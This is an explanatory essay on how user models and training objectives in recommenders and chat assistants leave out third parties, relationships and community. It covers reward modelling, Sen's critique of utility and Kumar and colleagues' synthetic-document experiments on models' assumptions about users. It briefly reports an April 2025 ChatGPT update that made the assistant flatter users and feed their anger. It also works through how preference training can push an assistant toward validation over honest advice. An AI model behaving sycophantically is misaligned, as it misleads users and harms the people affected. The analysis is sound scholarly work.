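# Individualist assumptions in user modelling and alternative objectives for machine learning

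## What a user model is and what makes one individualist

A user model is a computer system's representation, written out or learned, of what a person wants, believes and is likely to do. An objective is the quantity that engineers train or set the system to increase. Most software that recommends, advises or assists has both. The user model supplies predictions about the person, and the objective determines which of those predictions matter. Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists object that the usual user models and objectives are individualist. They mean, roughly, that designers treat the user as a separate person and assume the system needs to serve only that person's own satisfaction, output or well-being.

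*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) dates the beginnings of user modelling research to the late 1970s and describes one early success, a program called Grundy that acted as a librarian. Grundy assigned each reader to stereotypes, meaning ready-made sets of traits, suggested novels to match, and revised the stereotypes as readers responded. Many early systems asked people to fill in forms about themselves, which people found tiresome or intrusive, and developers now rely mostly on observing what users do.

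Only one of the thirteen definitions of "user model" and "user profile" that Purificato and colleagues collect expressly allows for a group of users. Their own definition refers to "an individual user's preferences, needs, behaviors, and demographic details". During the 2010s, researchers began to add social-network data to user models, in part to learn how people's connections influence their preferences. A friend's behaviour then serves as evidence about the user, which is different from considering how the friend is affected.

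### Three systems and their measures of success

A feed recommender decides which posts a person sees and in what order. Instagram's starts with posts from accounts the user follows. According to Meta's explanatory page *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a lightweight model picks out about 700 of these posts, and the system then scores and sorts about 500. The scores are based on a record of the user's behaviour, including likes, comments and reshares, time spent on each post, visits to the author's profile, and whether the user turns on a video's sound. The system uses this record to predict similar behaviour, including whether the first post will keep the user in the feed for longer.

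The social network X (2026) has gone further and published the code of its "For You" feed. It released the code of a new algorithm, built on the design of the language model Grok-1, in January 2026, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported, and updated it in May. A neural network reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each post, the probability of fifteen actions that the user might take. A weighted sum gives the post's score:

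score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the probability of action i and wᵢ is its weight. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a reply weight 10. A post with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, so it ranks higher in the feed. The reply may be kind or insulting, and the sum has no term for the person who receives it. X also uses filters to remove spam and violent posts, and a further step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

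The user model is harder to identify in a chat assistant. The system has the text of the conversation and, in some products, a memory of earlier ones. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) notes that assistants already infer a lot about a person from a single conversation, often without stating what they infer. Such a system usually gets its objective through preference training, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same request and engineers adjust the assistant to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Because people can't judge every answer, engineers often start by training a second model, called a reward model, on the collected judgments to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference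 training, works this way.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with a combination of reward signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind them: whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like it. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the assistant had begun to flatter users and feed their doubts and anger, and it suspects that the new signal contributed. Users' approval is evidently one part of the objective and can conflict with the other parts. The company's stated aim is broader than approval, since *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits it to optimising answers "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

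GitHub's Copilot, a workplace assistant that suggests code to programmers, comes with a dashboard for the employer. According to GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026), customers can examine usage across the enterprise, within one organisation, or for a single user on a given day. GitHub's measures include daily active users, average chat requests per user, and the acceptance rate (the percentage of suggestions that users accept). GitHub also counts lines of code and tracks pull requests, the proposed changes that colleagues typically review before the code goes into shared use.

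A dashboard of this kind measures use, and the company may train the underlying model on different signals. But an employer who uses these numbers to buy licences and plan staff training has in effect adopted them as the measure of success. A suggestion that one programmer accepts still counts as accepted if another later has to fix it. A team's figures are mostly totals and averages of its members' figures, though pull requests are a partial exception because they usually involve several people.

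### Three claims in one word

Describing such systems as "individualist" combines three separate claims. The one-user claim is that the system serves one person at a time. The self-interest claim is that this person pursues their own good. The separate-value claim is that all value can be located in separate people, so a friendship or a community counts only through its members' scores.

The one-user claim can be just a simplification. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether an AI system should follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests, and he mainly considers one person with one system before turning to groups. The claim can also reflect a division of labour. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, separates "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts,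 from third parties, whose interests Claude should still weigh. When Claude negotiates for a user, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them, much as a good lawyer would be. The claim is much stronger when only the user's score counts and nobody else's interests limit how the system raises it.

The self-interest claim concerns what the user model contains. Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the user's motive, keeping the person, the task and the assistant's role the same. From 1,625 scenarios of AI use, they generated four sets of synthetic documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, and trained a copy of a language model on each set. In one set, researchers use an assistant to review the literature so that peers and the public can benefit. In another, they do it to advance their own careers. The other two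 sets portray people who just want the task done and people who want to mislead funders and disadvantage rivals. After training, each copy's outputs agreed with the account of users in its documents. A designer can therefore keep the one-user arrangement without assuming that the user is selfish. The experiment also separates legitimate self-advancement from exploitation, which critics of self-interest sometimes conflate. X's formula doesn't include motive, so a like given out of loyalty to a friend raises the same term as one given out of amusement.

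The separate-value claim can be written mathematically. Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ measure how well each person's life is going, and let the value of a situation be some function W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ). Two situations that give every person the same score are then equally good, whatever relationships exist in each. Welfare economists call this condition welfarism. Suppose that two friends would fare just as well if they were strangers. A defender of the claim sees no loss if the friendship never existed, because any loss that mattered would have lowered somebody's score, and a sufficiently broad idea of well-being already includes having friends. The critic replies that friendship is good for people because it is worth having, so the score cannot be what makes it worth having, and that trust in a neighbourhood may decline well before anyone's score changes. The defender's argument depends on a very broad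 measure of well-being, so it is much weaker for a system that measures well-being by clicks.

A system built on the separate-value claim can still take everyone into account, as a utilitarian assistant would by aiming for the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, resembles utilitarianism in structure and probably suits it better than it suits theories based on rights. The resemblance is limited, because engineers could in principle choose a reward that describes the state of a friendship.

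### A quarrel with a friend

An assistant's designers can make the one-user claim without making either of the others. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her friend Ben over a holiday she cancelled, and she asks an assistant for help. The assistant could take instructions from Ana alone and draft a message only for her. Its designers need not think she is selfish, because the user model may represent her as worried mostly about how Ben feels. They also need not believe that the friendship matters only through the two friends' well-being. They may have set the assistant to favour repairing an old friendship even where both people would be about as content without it.

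Ana and Ben might instead use a mediation service together. Its user model represents each of them as trying to get the better deal, so the service proposes terms that neither can exploit: Ana pays the lost deposit and Ben picks the next date. But its designers count a case as a success if the friendship survives, and they value that for its own sake. This service therefore relies only on the self-interest claim.

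A rival service might be based on only the separate-value claim. In its user model, each friend cares about the other's happiness. The service adds up both friends' expected well-being, including the effect of that concern, and recommends the option with the higher total. If staying friends gives each of them a score of 6 and parting gives each of them 7, it recommends parting. The total includes both people's interests, and the model doesn't assume that either is selfish, but the friendship isn't given any value of its own.

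It can be hard to tell whether a real assistant's rules are individualist. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant from having any relationship with the user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one of its examples, a user feels like giving up on friends. The approved reply suggests telling the friends how the user feels, or talking to someone else the user trusts; the rejected reply encourages the user to turn to the assistant instead. The rule protects friendship by protecting the user's capacity and desire for it. A designer could have written it whether they valued friendship in itself or only for what it does for the user.

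The remedy depends on which claim is wrong. Evidence that most people are generous counts against a selfish user model but would not change X's formula. Adding Ben's well-being to the objective addresses the complaint that the assistant ignored him, but still gives the friendship no weight beyond its effects on the two friends.

The criticism comes from several traditions. Critics of "economic man", the self-interested chooser of economic theory, dispute its account of what motivates people. The economist Amartya Sen is among the best known of these critics. Care ethics starts from relationships in which people depend on others and respond to their needs. Communitarian philosophers stress how much shared ways of life make people who they are, and relational ethics, which includes the southern African tradition of Ubuntu, puts relationships at the centre of morality. In *Atomist or Holist?*,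 Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2023) describe a dispute among data scientists and group communitarians and care ethicists on the "holist" side. On the other side are "atomists", who see the self as autonomous and prefer to coordinate people through incentives and markets. Their scheme also covers whether facts can be separated from values, and they concede that it risks oversimplifying. For example, the same person could hold atomist views about science and holist views about friendship.

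### Trust, care and community

Here, a community means people who have relationships with one another and share some expectations or undertakings. A cluster of viewers who like the same videos is not necessarily a community, since they may never have interacted.

Care means attending to a particular person's needs and acting on them, usually over time. It differs from satisfying requests, because a person in need may not ask. AI companies also use the word for the attitude they want an assistant to show. Anthropic, for instance, wants Claude's helpfulness to come from "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing". An assistant's care for Ana in this sense is different from Ana's care for Ben, and an assistant could be attentive to Ana while making her less attentive to Ben.

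Trust has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is trust in a system, which is a user's readiness to rely on it, for example by sending a message it drafted without checking the advice behind it. Greene and colleagues describe a similar relation between fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, and the people on whose behalf they have the power to decide. The fiduciary knows more, the other person depends on them, and the fiduciary owes that person loyalty in return. Greene and colleagues are writing about data scientists, but a user who cannot check an assistant's advice is in much the same position as the person who depends on a fiduciary.

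Trust is a readiness to depend on what another person will choose to do. Economists measure it with the trust game. One player starts with, say, $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player may return some of it. If the sender gives all $10, the second player receives $30 and can return $15, leaving both with $15. If the second player returns nothing, the sender loses everything. Researchers also use questionnaires about trust in people generally, and the two measures can give conflicting results. Kumar and colleagues used both on their language models. Copies of Qwen3-32B trained on text about exploitative users reported the least general trust, yet they sent more money to strangers than the original model did. In a second model, OLMo, the same training reduced the amount sent. These results concern language models, not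 people, but they are a reason for anyone who proposes trust as an objective to specify how to measure it.

Trust in a system and trust between people can also move in opposite directions. If Ana starts relying on the assistant's reading of her friend Ben instead of asking him, her trust in the assistant may grow while her trust in Ben declines. A survey of her satisfaction with the assistant would detect only the first change.

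## How training objectives leave other people out

A training objective can leave out people other than the user at any of four steps. Somebody supplies a signal, the company records it, engineers fit a model to the record, and they then set the system to maximise what the model predicts. Feed recommenders and chat assistants both go through these steps, though they collect different signals.

### From clicks to a ranking

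The viewer of a feed supplies the training signal, mostly without meaning to, by scrolling, pausing, liking or replying. The company stores each event as a row recording who the viewer was, which post appeared and what the viewer did. Engineers fit a model to these rows, and the system ranks new posts by the model's predictions. X, for example, ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions.

Suppose a mutual acquaintance posts a joke about how badly Ben took the cancelled holiday, and Ana likes it. Her like becomes a row in the training data, and she will probably see more posts of that sort. If Ben sees the joke and blocks its author, that becomes a row too, but under a formula like X's it mainly helps to predict what Ben himself will block. The score of the next joke in Ana's feed depends on what Ana is likely to do. Better prediction would fit the ranking more closely to her reactions without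 helping Ben. A filter may remove abusive posts, but this joke is probably too mild to be removed.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many papers on recommenders set the task as showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, and presume that these are the items people find most rewarding. The presumption comes from economics, where "revealed preference" means working out what people prefer from what they choose. On this view, a click both predicts behaviour and indicates benefit. Edelman and Tan argue in an undated draft memo that businesses have exploited the gap between behaviour and benefit, with social media platforms producing addiction-like behaviour while appearing to serve users' preferences.

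### From ratings to a reward

In preference training, a person compares two answers. Suppose Ana tells an assistant about the quarrel and receives two replies. One says she was right to cancel and Ben is overreacting, and the other advises her to apologise. She picks one, and the developer stores her request, both answers and her choice. This record has no field for how the answers affect anyone else, or for why she chose as she did.

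Engineers then fit a reward model to many such rows, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into the probability that A is chosen. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 1. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

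Tan and colleagues describe a common assumption about how people choose, called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the option with the highest utility. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which therefore models the rater as someone who tries to pick the answer with more utility but sometimes makes a mistake.

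Suppose that, in the quarrel, the validating answer is worth 2 to Ana and −3 to Ben, because she then sends him a cold message. The advice to apologise is worth 1 to her and 2 to him. If Ana's ratings reflect only her own benefit, she will choose the validating answer with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73, and a reward model fitted to ratings like hers will score that answer one point higher than the advice to apologise.

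In the last step, engineers train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This can turn a moderate preference into a fixed response. If the penalty has a coefficient of 0.1 and the original model gave each answer half the time, the best policy under that objective validates Ana at odds of e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000 to 1. Real training may stop well short of this, but the 27% of choices that favoured an apology can still have very little influence on the finished assistant.

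Suppose instead that the objective kept a weight of 1 on Ana's welfare and added a weight of λ on Ben's. Validation would score 2 − 3λ and the apology would score 1 + 2λ, so the apology would score higher whenever λ was above 0.2.

| Weight on Ben's welfare | Validation | Apology | Chance that validation is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% |
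| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2% |

To meet the threshold, designers need to count Ben at only a fifth of Ana, but that fraction depends on measuring both people on one scale. If Ben's figures should be −6 and 4, the threshold falls to 0.1, and Ana's ratings cannot show which figures are right. Tan and colleagues argue that any such comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. A more practical obstacle is that nobody recorded Ben's −3 or his 2, so engineers would have nothing to multiply by whatever weight they chose.

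### When someone other than the user judges

Much preference data comes from hired raters instead of users. Tan and colleagues point out that these raters typically judge an answer against a standard, such as how well it follows the instructions or whether it is truthful, rather than by how much they would enjoy it as users. In the quarrel, a hired rater gets no comfort from hearing that Ana was right, and if the company instructs raters to consider people outside the conversation, they may well prefer the apology. The engineers could then keep the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged.

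Hired raters still read only Ana's side of the story, and their judgments depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Tan and colleagues imagine that most people would say yes if asked whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. That answer may be a fair guide to the respondents' own immediate welfare, but it is a poor guide to what should happen overall because the writers who hold the copyright have not had a say. One remedy Tan and colleagues consider is to give the copyright holders a veto. For judgments about harm, they suggest recruiting raters from the people the harm would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about it.

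It also matters who the raters are. If a company trains one reward model on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting system optimises what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences". Developers usually test a reward model on judgments they held back from training, but this test would not reveal a blind spot that the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about raters working under sustained strain. If the held-back judgments come from the same strained raters, the test cannot expose the distortion. The size of that effect is unknown, but the reasoning applies equally to raters who habitually overlook third parties. A reward model could agree with them almost perfectly and have the same habit, and a second model trained to imitate their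 judgments could pass it on with no human rater involved.

Written principles are another source of the signal. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles, and engineers then train it on the revisions. A principle can mention third parties, as the constitution for Claude does, and outsiders can check whether it does, which is a clear improvement over an unstated assumption in thousands of ratings. However, an instruction to weigh other people's interests doesn't specify how much weight to give them. The model has to set the equivalent of λ case by case, based on its earlier training, and it works from the same one-sided account of the quarrel.

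Harmlessness rules usually set a limit. Suppose a rule forbids any answer that harms a third party by more than 5 points. Ben loses 3 points from validation, so it passes, and the assistant can choose it because Ana gains more from it. If the limit were 2, the rule would exclude validation. Neither version gives the apology any credit for the 2 points it brings Ben. A limit protects people from serious harm but gives the assistant no reason to do them any good, and most of what happens between friends falls well within the limit.

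In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) derive training methods that combine the two approaches by maximising total welfare while capping how much any one person or group may lose. They test these methods on people's recorded preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The caps cover only the people whose preferences the designers have collected. For a kidney programme, that could in principle be everyone concerned, but for a private chat about a friend, it is usually just the user.

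### Can a utility function include other people?

Defenders of the standard methods can reasonably reply that a utility function only ranks outcomes, and the ranking doesn't have to be selfish. If Ana cares about Ben, her preferences will reflect that. Suppose she counts his welfare at half her own when she rates the answers. Validation is then worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to her, the apology is worth 1 + 1 = 2, and she picks validation only 18% of the time. The ordinary pipeline, with no extra term for Ben, produces an assistant that recommends an apology. Economists have more detailed formulas for such preferences, and Tan and colleagues mention "recursive" utility functions, in which one person's utility depends partly on another's.

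Sen (1977), the critics' best-known source, concedes in *Rational Fools* that unselfish choices can also be represented as maximising utility. He begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that self-interest alone moves every agent, although he thought real people were "for the most part" impure egoists. Sen gives two reasons why the assumption survived. Economists had inherited an abstract question, whether self-seeking behaviour could produce a good result for everyone, and this question determined the kind of person in their models. They also used revealed preference, in which a theorist who sees someone choose x over y says that they prefer x and assigns x the higher utility. Anyone who chooses consistently will then appear to maximise their own utility, whether they are an egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant.

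So the word "utility" doesn't show that people are selfish, which helps the defender. But Sen also concludes that if the theorist would describe every consistent chooser in this way, the description doesn't show that the choice was good for the person who made it. Choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare is just one. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen says that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent the person's interests and welfare, sum up what the person thinks should be done, and describe what the person actually does. He writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", and his essay takes its title from this passage.

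Sen separates two ways of caring about others. In sympathy, concern for other people directly affects one's own welfare, as when hearing about torture makes a person feel sick. In commitment, the person may feel no worse but thinks that torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes the line that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Sen doesn't suppose that committed people are saints or that they serve humanity as a whole. Many commitments are to groups that he places between oneself and everyone else, such as families, friends, local communities and social classes.

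Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, explains how to distinguish sympathy from commitment. Someone who acts from sympathy helps another person for the sake of the welfare she herself expects to gain, and would not act without that prospect. This is why Sen calls such actions egoistic in an important sense. Someone who acts from commitment has a reason that would lead her to act whatever she expected to gain. She may well end up happier too, so the test is whether she would have acted without expecting that benefit.

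Sympathy and commitment can produce the same row of training data. Ana might choose the apology because the thought of Ben's distress upsets her, or because she let him down and believes she owes him one. The Bradley-Terry formula treats the two choices identically. This is harmless if the assistant can only give these two answers, but it matters once the assistant can affect how Ana feels. If her motive is sympathy, the assistant can relieve her distress by helping Ben or by persuading her that he is fine. If her motive is commitment, she still owes Ben an apology after being persuaded that he is fine, although she may no longer realize it.

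Suppose Ana still gives Ben's welfare half the weight of her own, but the validating answer now adds, falsely, that Ben will have forgotten the quarrel by next week. She believes it and takes his loss to be 0 instead of 3. Her value for validation rises from 0.5 to 2, the same as for the apology, so she chooses it half the time instead of 18% of the time, although Ben is no better off. Peacock notes that Sen would not call this sympathy, since for Sen one person's welfare has to respond to another's actual welfare and not to a mistaken belief about it. A reward model fitted to Ana's ratings reflects Ben's welfare only through her beliefs about it.

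Other philosophers think Sen proposes a bigger change than he needs. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, rejects revealed preference, as Sen does, but defends a single notion of preference. Peter and Schmid (2005) summarise the dispute in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. Hausman takes a preference to be an all-things-considered ranking, with commitments among the factors behind it. Philip Pettit also argues that rational choice theory, properly interpreted, can accommodate committed action. Schmid sides with Sen and thinks committed people often act on goals they hold jointly with others. Sen himself proposes a richer structure of "metarankings", or rankings of preference rankings, according to the abstract of *Rational Fools* (1977). For example, Ana might rank the preferences she would have as a loyal friend above the ones she has when she is angry.

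Hausman's answer seems sufficient to defend the mathematics, since a designer can write down one ranking that includes Ana's sympathy, her commitments and her own comfort. But it cannot justify inferring that ranking from her ratings, or inferring what benefits her from that ranking. Tan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference that designers tend to confuse: preferences about one's own welfare, preferences with everything considered, and "elicited" preferences, meaning whatever a particular training method collects. A thumbs-up is an elicited preference. It may express relief, gratitude for good advice, or moral approval of the advice.

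The timing of a rating adds to the difficulty. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people have several layers of preference at once, from immediate wants to long-term commitments and abstract values, and that these can conflict. It also cites research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose, rate or price the same options. A rating given seconds after reading an answer is likely to reflect the wish for reassurance. A month later, Ana might rate the same answer lower because she has lost a friend.

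Ben would be poorly protected even if the ratings were perfect. Under the defender's reply, his welfare counts only as much as Ana cares about it, so it counts for nothing if she is indifferent to him and negatively if she wants to hurt him. A defender can accept this and say that the law or harmlessness rules should protect Ben. Alternatively, the designers can give his welfare its own weight, as in the table above, but then the objective is no longer just Ana's utility function.

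### The 2026 survey of alignment research

Sen was writing about economics. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far the thinking he criticised had spread into machine learning. They started from four highly cited papers on preference training and assistants, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt with values as a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered thirteen questions about how it treated human values.

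Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. They also found that 82% used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles. Utility maximisation appeared, openly or implicitly, in 87%, and 91% did not say which group of people's values the system should follow. Smart and colleagues trace this pattern to revealed preference and rational choice theory. They argue that anyone who adopts these methods also adopts the beliefs that values are individual, rational, static and abstract, that they reduce to a single scale, and that people maximise them.

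The figures for preferences and utility are believable, and the annotators agreed on those questions about 85% of the time. But the selection of papers accounts for part of the result, because all 94 cite founding works of preference training, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into that technique. The sample also ends in 2024, so it provides little evidence about more recent methods based on written principles.

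Smart and colleagues' finding on individualism is less reliable. They report that most papers took values from individual interactions rather than from communities or other groups, but the annotators agreed on this question only 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.03, the lowest for any question, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators evidently had trouble deciding what counts as an individual approach. Researchers need to separate the different claims that "individualism" covers before counting the papers that make them.

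Smart and colleagues also take their philosophical argument too far when they write that economic theory assumes people to be entirely self-interested. That holds for Edgeworth's first principle, but not for every use of a utility function, as Sen's altruist and militant show. Their stronger point is that the choice of method settles a moral question without discussion. A team that collects pairwise ratings and maximises the fitted score has decided whose reactions matter and what those reactions stand for. If the team's paper doesn't define values, readers cannot easily challenge that decision.

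### Adding up more users

The obvious remedy is to count more people, and preference training already does so in one sense. Researchers first designed it for a single person's feedback, but developers now almost always pool the judgments of many raters. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns points for every rival it beats. Pooling has known faults as a form of voting. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues list work showing that it can give minorities too little weight.

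A famous theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support adding up. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs about the facts. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

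Here x is an outcome, Uᵢ(x) is its utility for person i, and wᵢ is that person's fixed weight. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal. The theorem applies to whoever is in the sum, but it does not determine who should be included.

If a thousand people in Ana's position rate the two answers, the average gap between their ratings of validation and apology is still 1. The developer now has a more precise estimate of what people like Ana want but has learned nothing about people like Ben.

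An objective that adds up users' ratings can select an outcome that is worse for all of them, even when everyone affected is a user and every rating has equal weight. Suppose Ben also uses the assistant and asks about the same quarrel. Each friend can receive validation or advice to apologise, with the same effects as before. If both receive validation, each rates it 2, for a total of 4. If both receive advice to apologise, each rates it 1, for a total of 2. The objective therefore favours validating both. But each friend is also affected by what the other does. If both are validated, each gains 2 from their own answer and loses 3 because of the other's, ending at −1. If both apologise, each gains 1 from their own apology and 2 from the other's, ending at 3.

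Economists call an effect like Ben's −3 an externality, because it falls on someone outside the transaction. The sum of ratings leaves it out because each person rates only their own conversation. To include it, the developer would have to ask both friends later how things had turned out and determine which of the assistant's answers had contributed. That would be much slower than collecting a thumbs-up, and asking Ben might reveal that Ana had talked about him.

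The reply that utility can include concern for other people creates a further problem when utilities are added together, because some people are counted more than others. Harsanyi's sum makes most sense when each term covers one person's own welfare. If Ana's term includes half of Ben's welfare and Ben has a term of his own, the total counts his welfare one and a half times. At the same rate, a man with ten devoted friends would count six times, and a man with no friends only once. The designers could remove the concern for others before adding, but they would need to know how much of each rating reflected it.

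Newer methods make the rule for combining raters' judgments explicit, which at least lets people debate it. MaxMin-RLHF optimises for the group of raters that does worst, and personalised methods fit a separate reward to each user. Both can help a minority whose judgments would otherwise be outweighed, but neither includes people who supplied no judgments. A personalised reward follows Ana's own reactions even more closely than a pooled one does.

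Even a complete and accurate sum would be welfarist, so it would give relationships no value of their own. Suppose everyone on two streets has the same welfare, but neighbours on the first mind each other's children while those on the second all pay a childcare company. Both streets get the same total. A model might use trust between the neighbours to predict their welfare, but that trust would affect the total only through the prediction. Harsanyi's theorem makes this a requirement. In the version that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, one condition is that the system must be indifferent between two outcomes whenever every person is. A designer who wants the system to favour the first street, even if nobody would be better off there, cannot achieve this by changing the weights and has to give up that condition.

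A welfarist would keep the condition, but could still agree with Edelman and Tan that the usual measures are bad at detecting a loss of trust. In their memo, they describe a "social fabric" of trust and cooperation, and argue that measures of consumption and engagement would be unlikely to register any decline in it. The neighbours who switch to the childcare company add to recorded transactions from the first week, but they may not notice what they have lost until someone falls ill and there is nobody on the street to ask for help. Edelman and Tan would either add information about norms and values to utility functions or rebuild the theory around norms and values. Tan and colleagues would make standards suited to an assistant's role the target, instead of preferences.

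## What language models assume about users and what they advise

A chat assistant's model of its users comes largely from text, whatever target its designers choose. Before any rater compares two answers, engineers train the underlying language model on a very large body of writing. They adjust its weights, the internal numbers that later produce the reply to Ana, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Some of this writing describes people, and a little of it describes people using AI. If sentences that begin "Most people ask chatbots to help them" usually go on to mention work and seldom fraud, training makes the continuation about work more likely.

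Kumar and colleagues call a model's general expectation about its users' intentions a "social prior". In statistics, a prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence in the case. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that people who mean harm are three times as likely as other people to ask for help in writing to an ex-partner. If one user in a hundred means harm, such a request raises the odds that the user means harm from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. If half of all users mean harm, it raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. A language model need not perform this calculation, but the rule shows how two models could interpret the same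 request differently without either ignoring the evidence.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish large analyses of how people use their assistants, and Anthropic also reports on fraud and other misuse. Journalists and users write their own accounts. Much of this writing will probably enter the training data of later models, so many articles about cheating students could affect how a later model treats students who aren't cheating.

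Training after this first stage can change the expectation. In an exploratory comparison, Kumar and colleagues asked successive versions of the OLMo model what people mainly want from AI. An early version, with only enough conversational training to answer the questions, put completing a task first. The finished assistant put legitimate self-advancement first, as did five leading commercial models. That may be a fair estimate, since many people use assistants for their own work and study. It is also a version of the self-interest claim, and the models could have learned it without any designer writing it down.

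### Four accounts of the same users

The main experiment tested how such descriptions affect a model. After dropping 50 scenarios in which at least one of the four motives was implausible, Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on their four sets of invented documents, which differ only in the motive they give AI users. In one group of news articles, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. Depending on the version, the manager wants to make the product usable for people with severe motor impairments, gain influence in the company, meet a project milestone, or deceive executives into approving a bigger budget. Each copy learned to predict the next word in about 12,000 documents, or 11 million words.

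In one test, a trust game, Kumar and colleagues showed each copy a record of how the other player had treated ten earlier partners. When the record was fair, antisocial copies, trained on accounts of exploitative users, sent $7.30 of their $10 to a person but $3.70 to someone described as a regular user of AI assistants. Prosocial copies, trained on accounts of helpful users, sent about $8.60 to both. When the record was exploitative, antisocial copies sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. General pessimism about getting money back would have reduced both amounts.

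Prosocial copies sent nothing to a person after three exploitative exchanges but $4.30 after ten, when the evidence of exploitation was stronger. A favourable assumption about people can evidently be as badly calibrated as a hostile one. The reversal is also a reason to doubt that the game measures anything as stable as trust.

Kumar and colleagues also gave the copies ordinary requests. They used 300 tasks, each worded in benign, ambiguous and malicious versions, and had the model label the user's intent as positive, neutral or negative. In some trials, the same fictional user had already made five requests with either a helpful or an exploitative purpose. For example, a teacher might have asked for a lesson outline that suited students with different levels of preparation, or for one that gave the teacher's own class an advantage over the class next door. In a separate test, each copy described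 what the user seemed to want before answering one of 300 requests for personal advice.

Kumar and colleagues report the self-advancing copies mostly in their appendices. These copies matter most for the argument about individualism because their documents portray users as self-interested but not exploitative.

| Measure | Original model | Self-advancing | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests labelled negative | at most 2% | at most 2% | 78% |
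| Ambiguous requests labelled negative | at most 23% | at most 23% | 99% |
| Effect of an exploitative rather than a helpful history on ambiguous requests | +9 points | +26 points | 0 points |
| Descriptions of the user that mention manipulation, coercion or similar | 5% | at most 8% | 36% |
| Descriptions of the user as seeking validation or reassurance | 27% | 12% | 17% |

Copies that assumed self-interest did not become suspicious, and they still responded to evidence. When the user's earlier requests had been exploitative, their share of negative labels rose by 26 percentage points. The rise was similar for the prosocial copies (29 points) and the task-instrumental copies (28 points), so the extra sensitivity probably comes from training on thousands of documents about motives of any kind. The antisocial copies labelled nearly every ambiguous request as negative, even when the user's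 earlier requests had been helpful.

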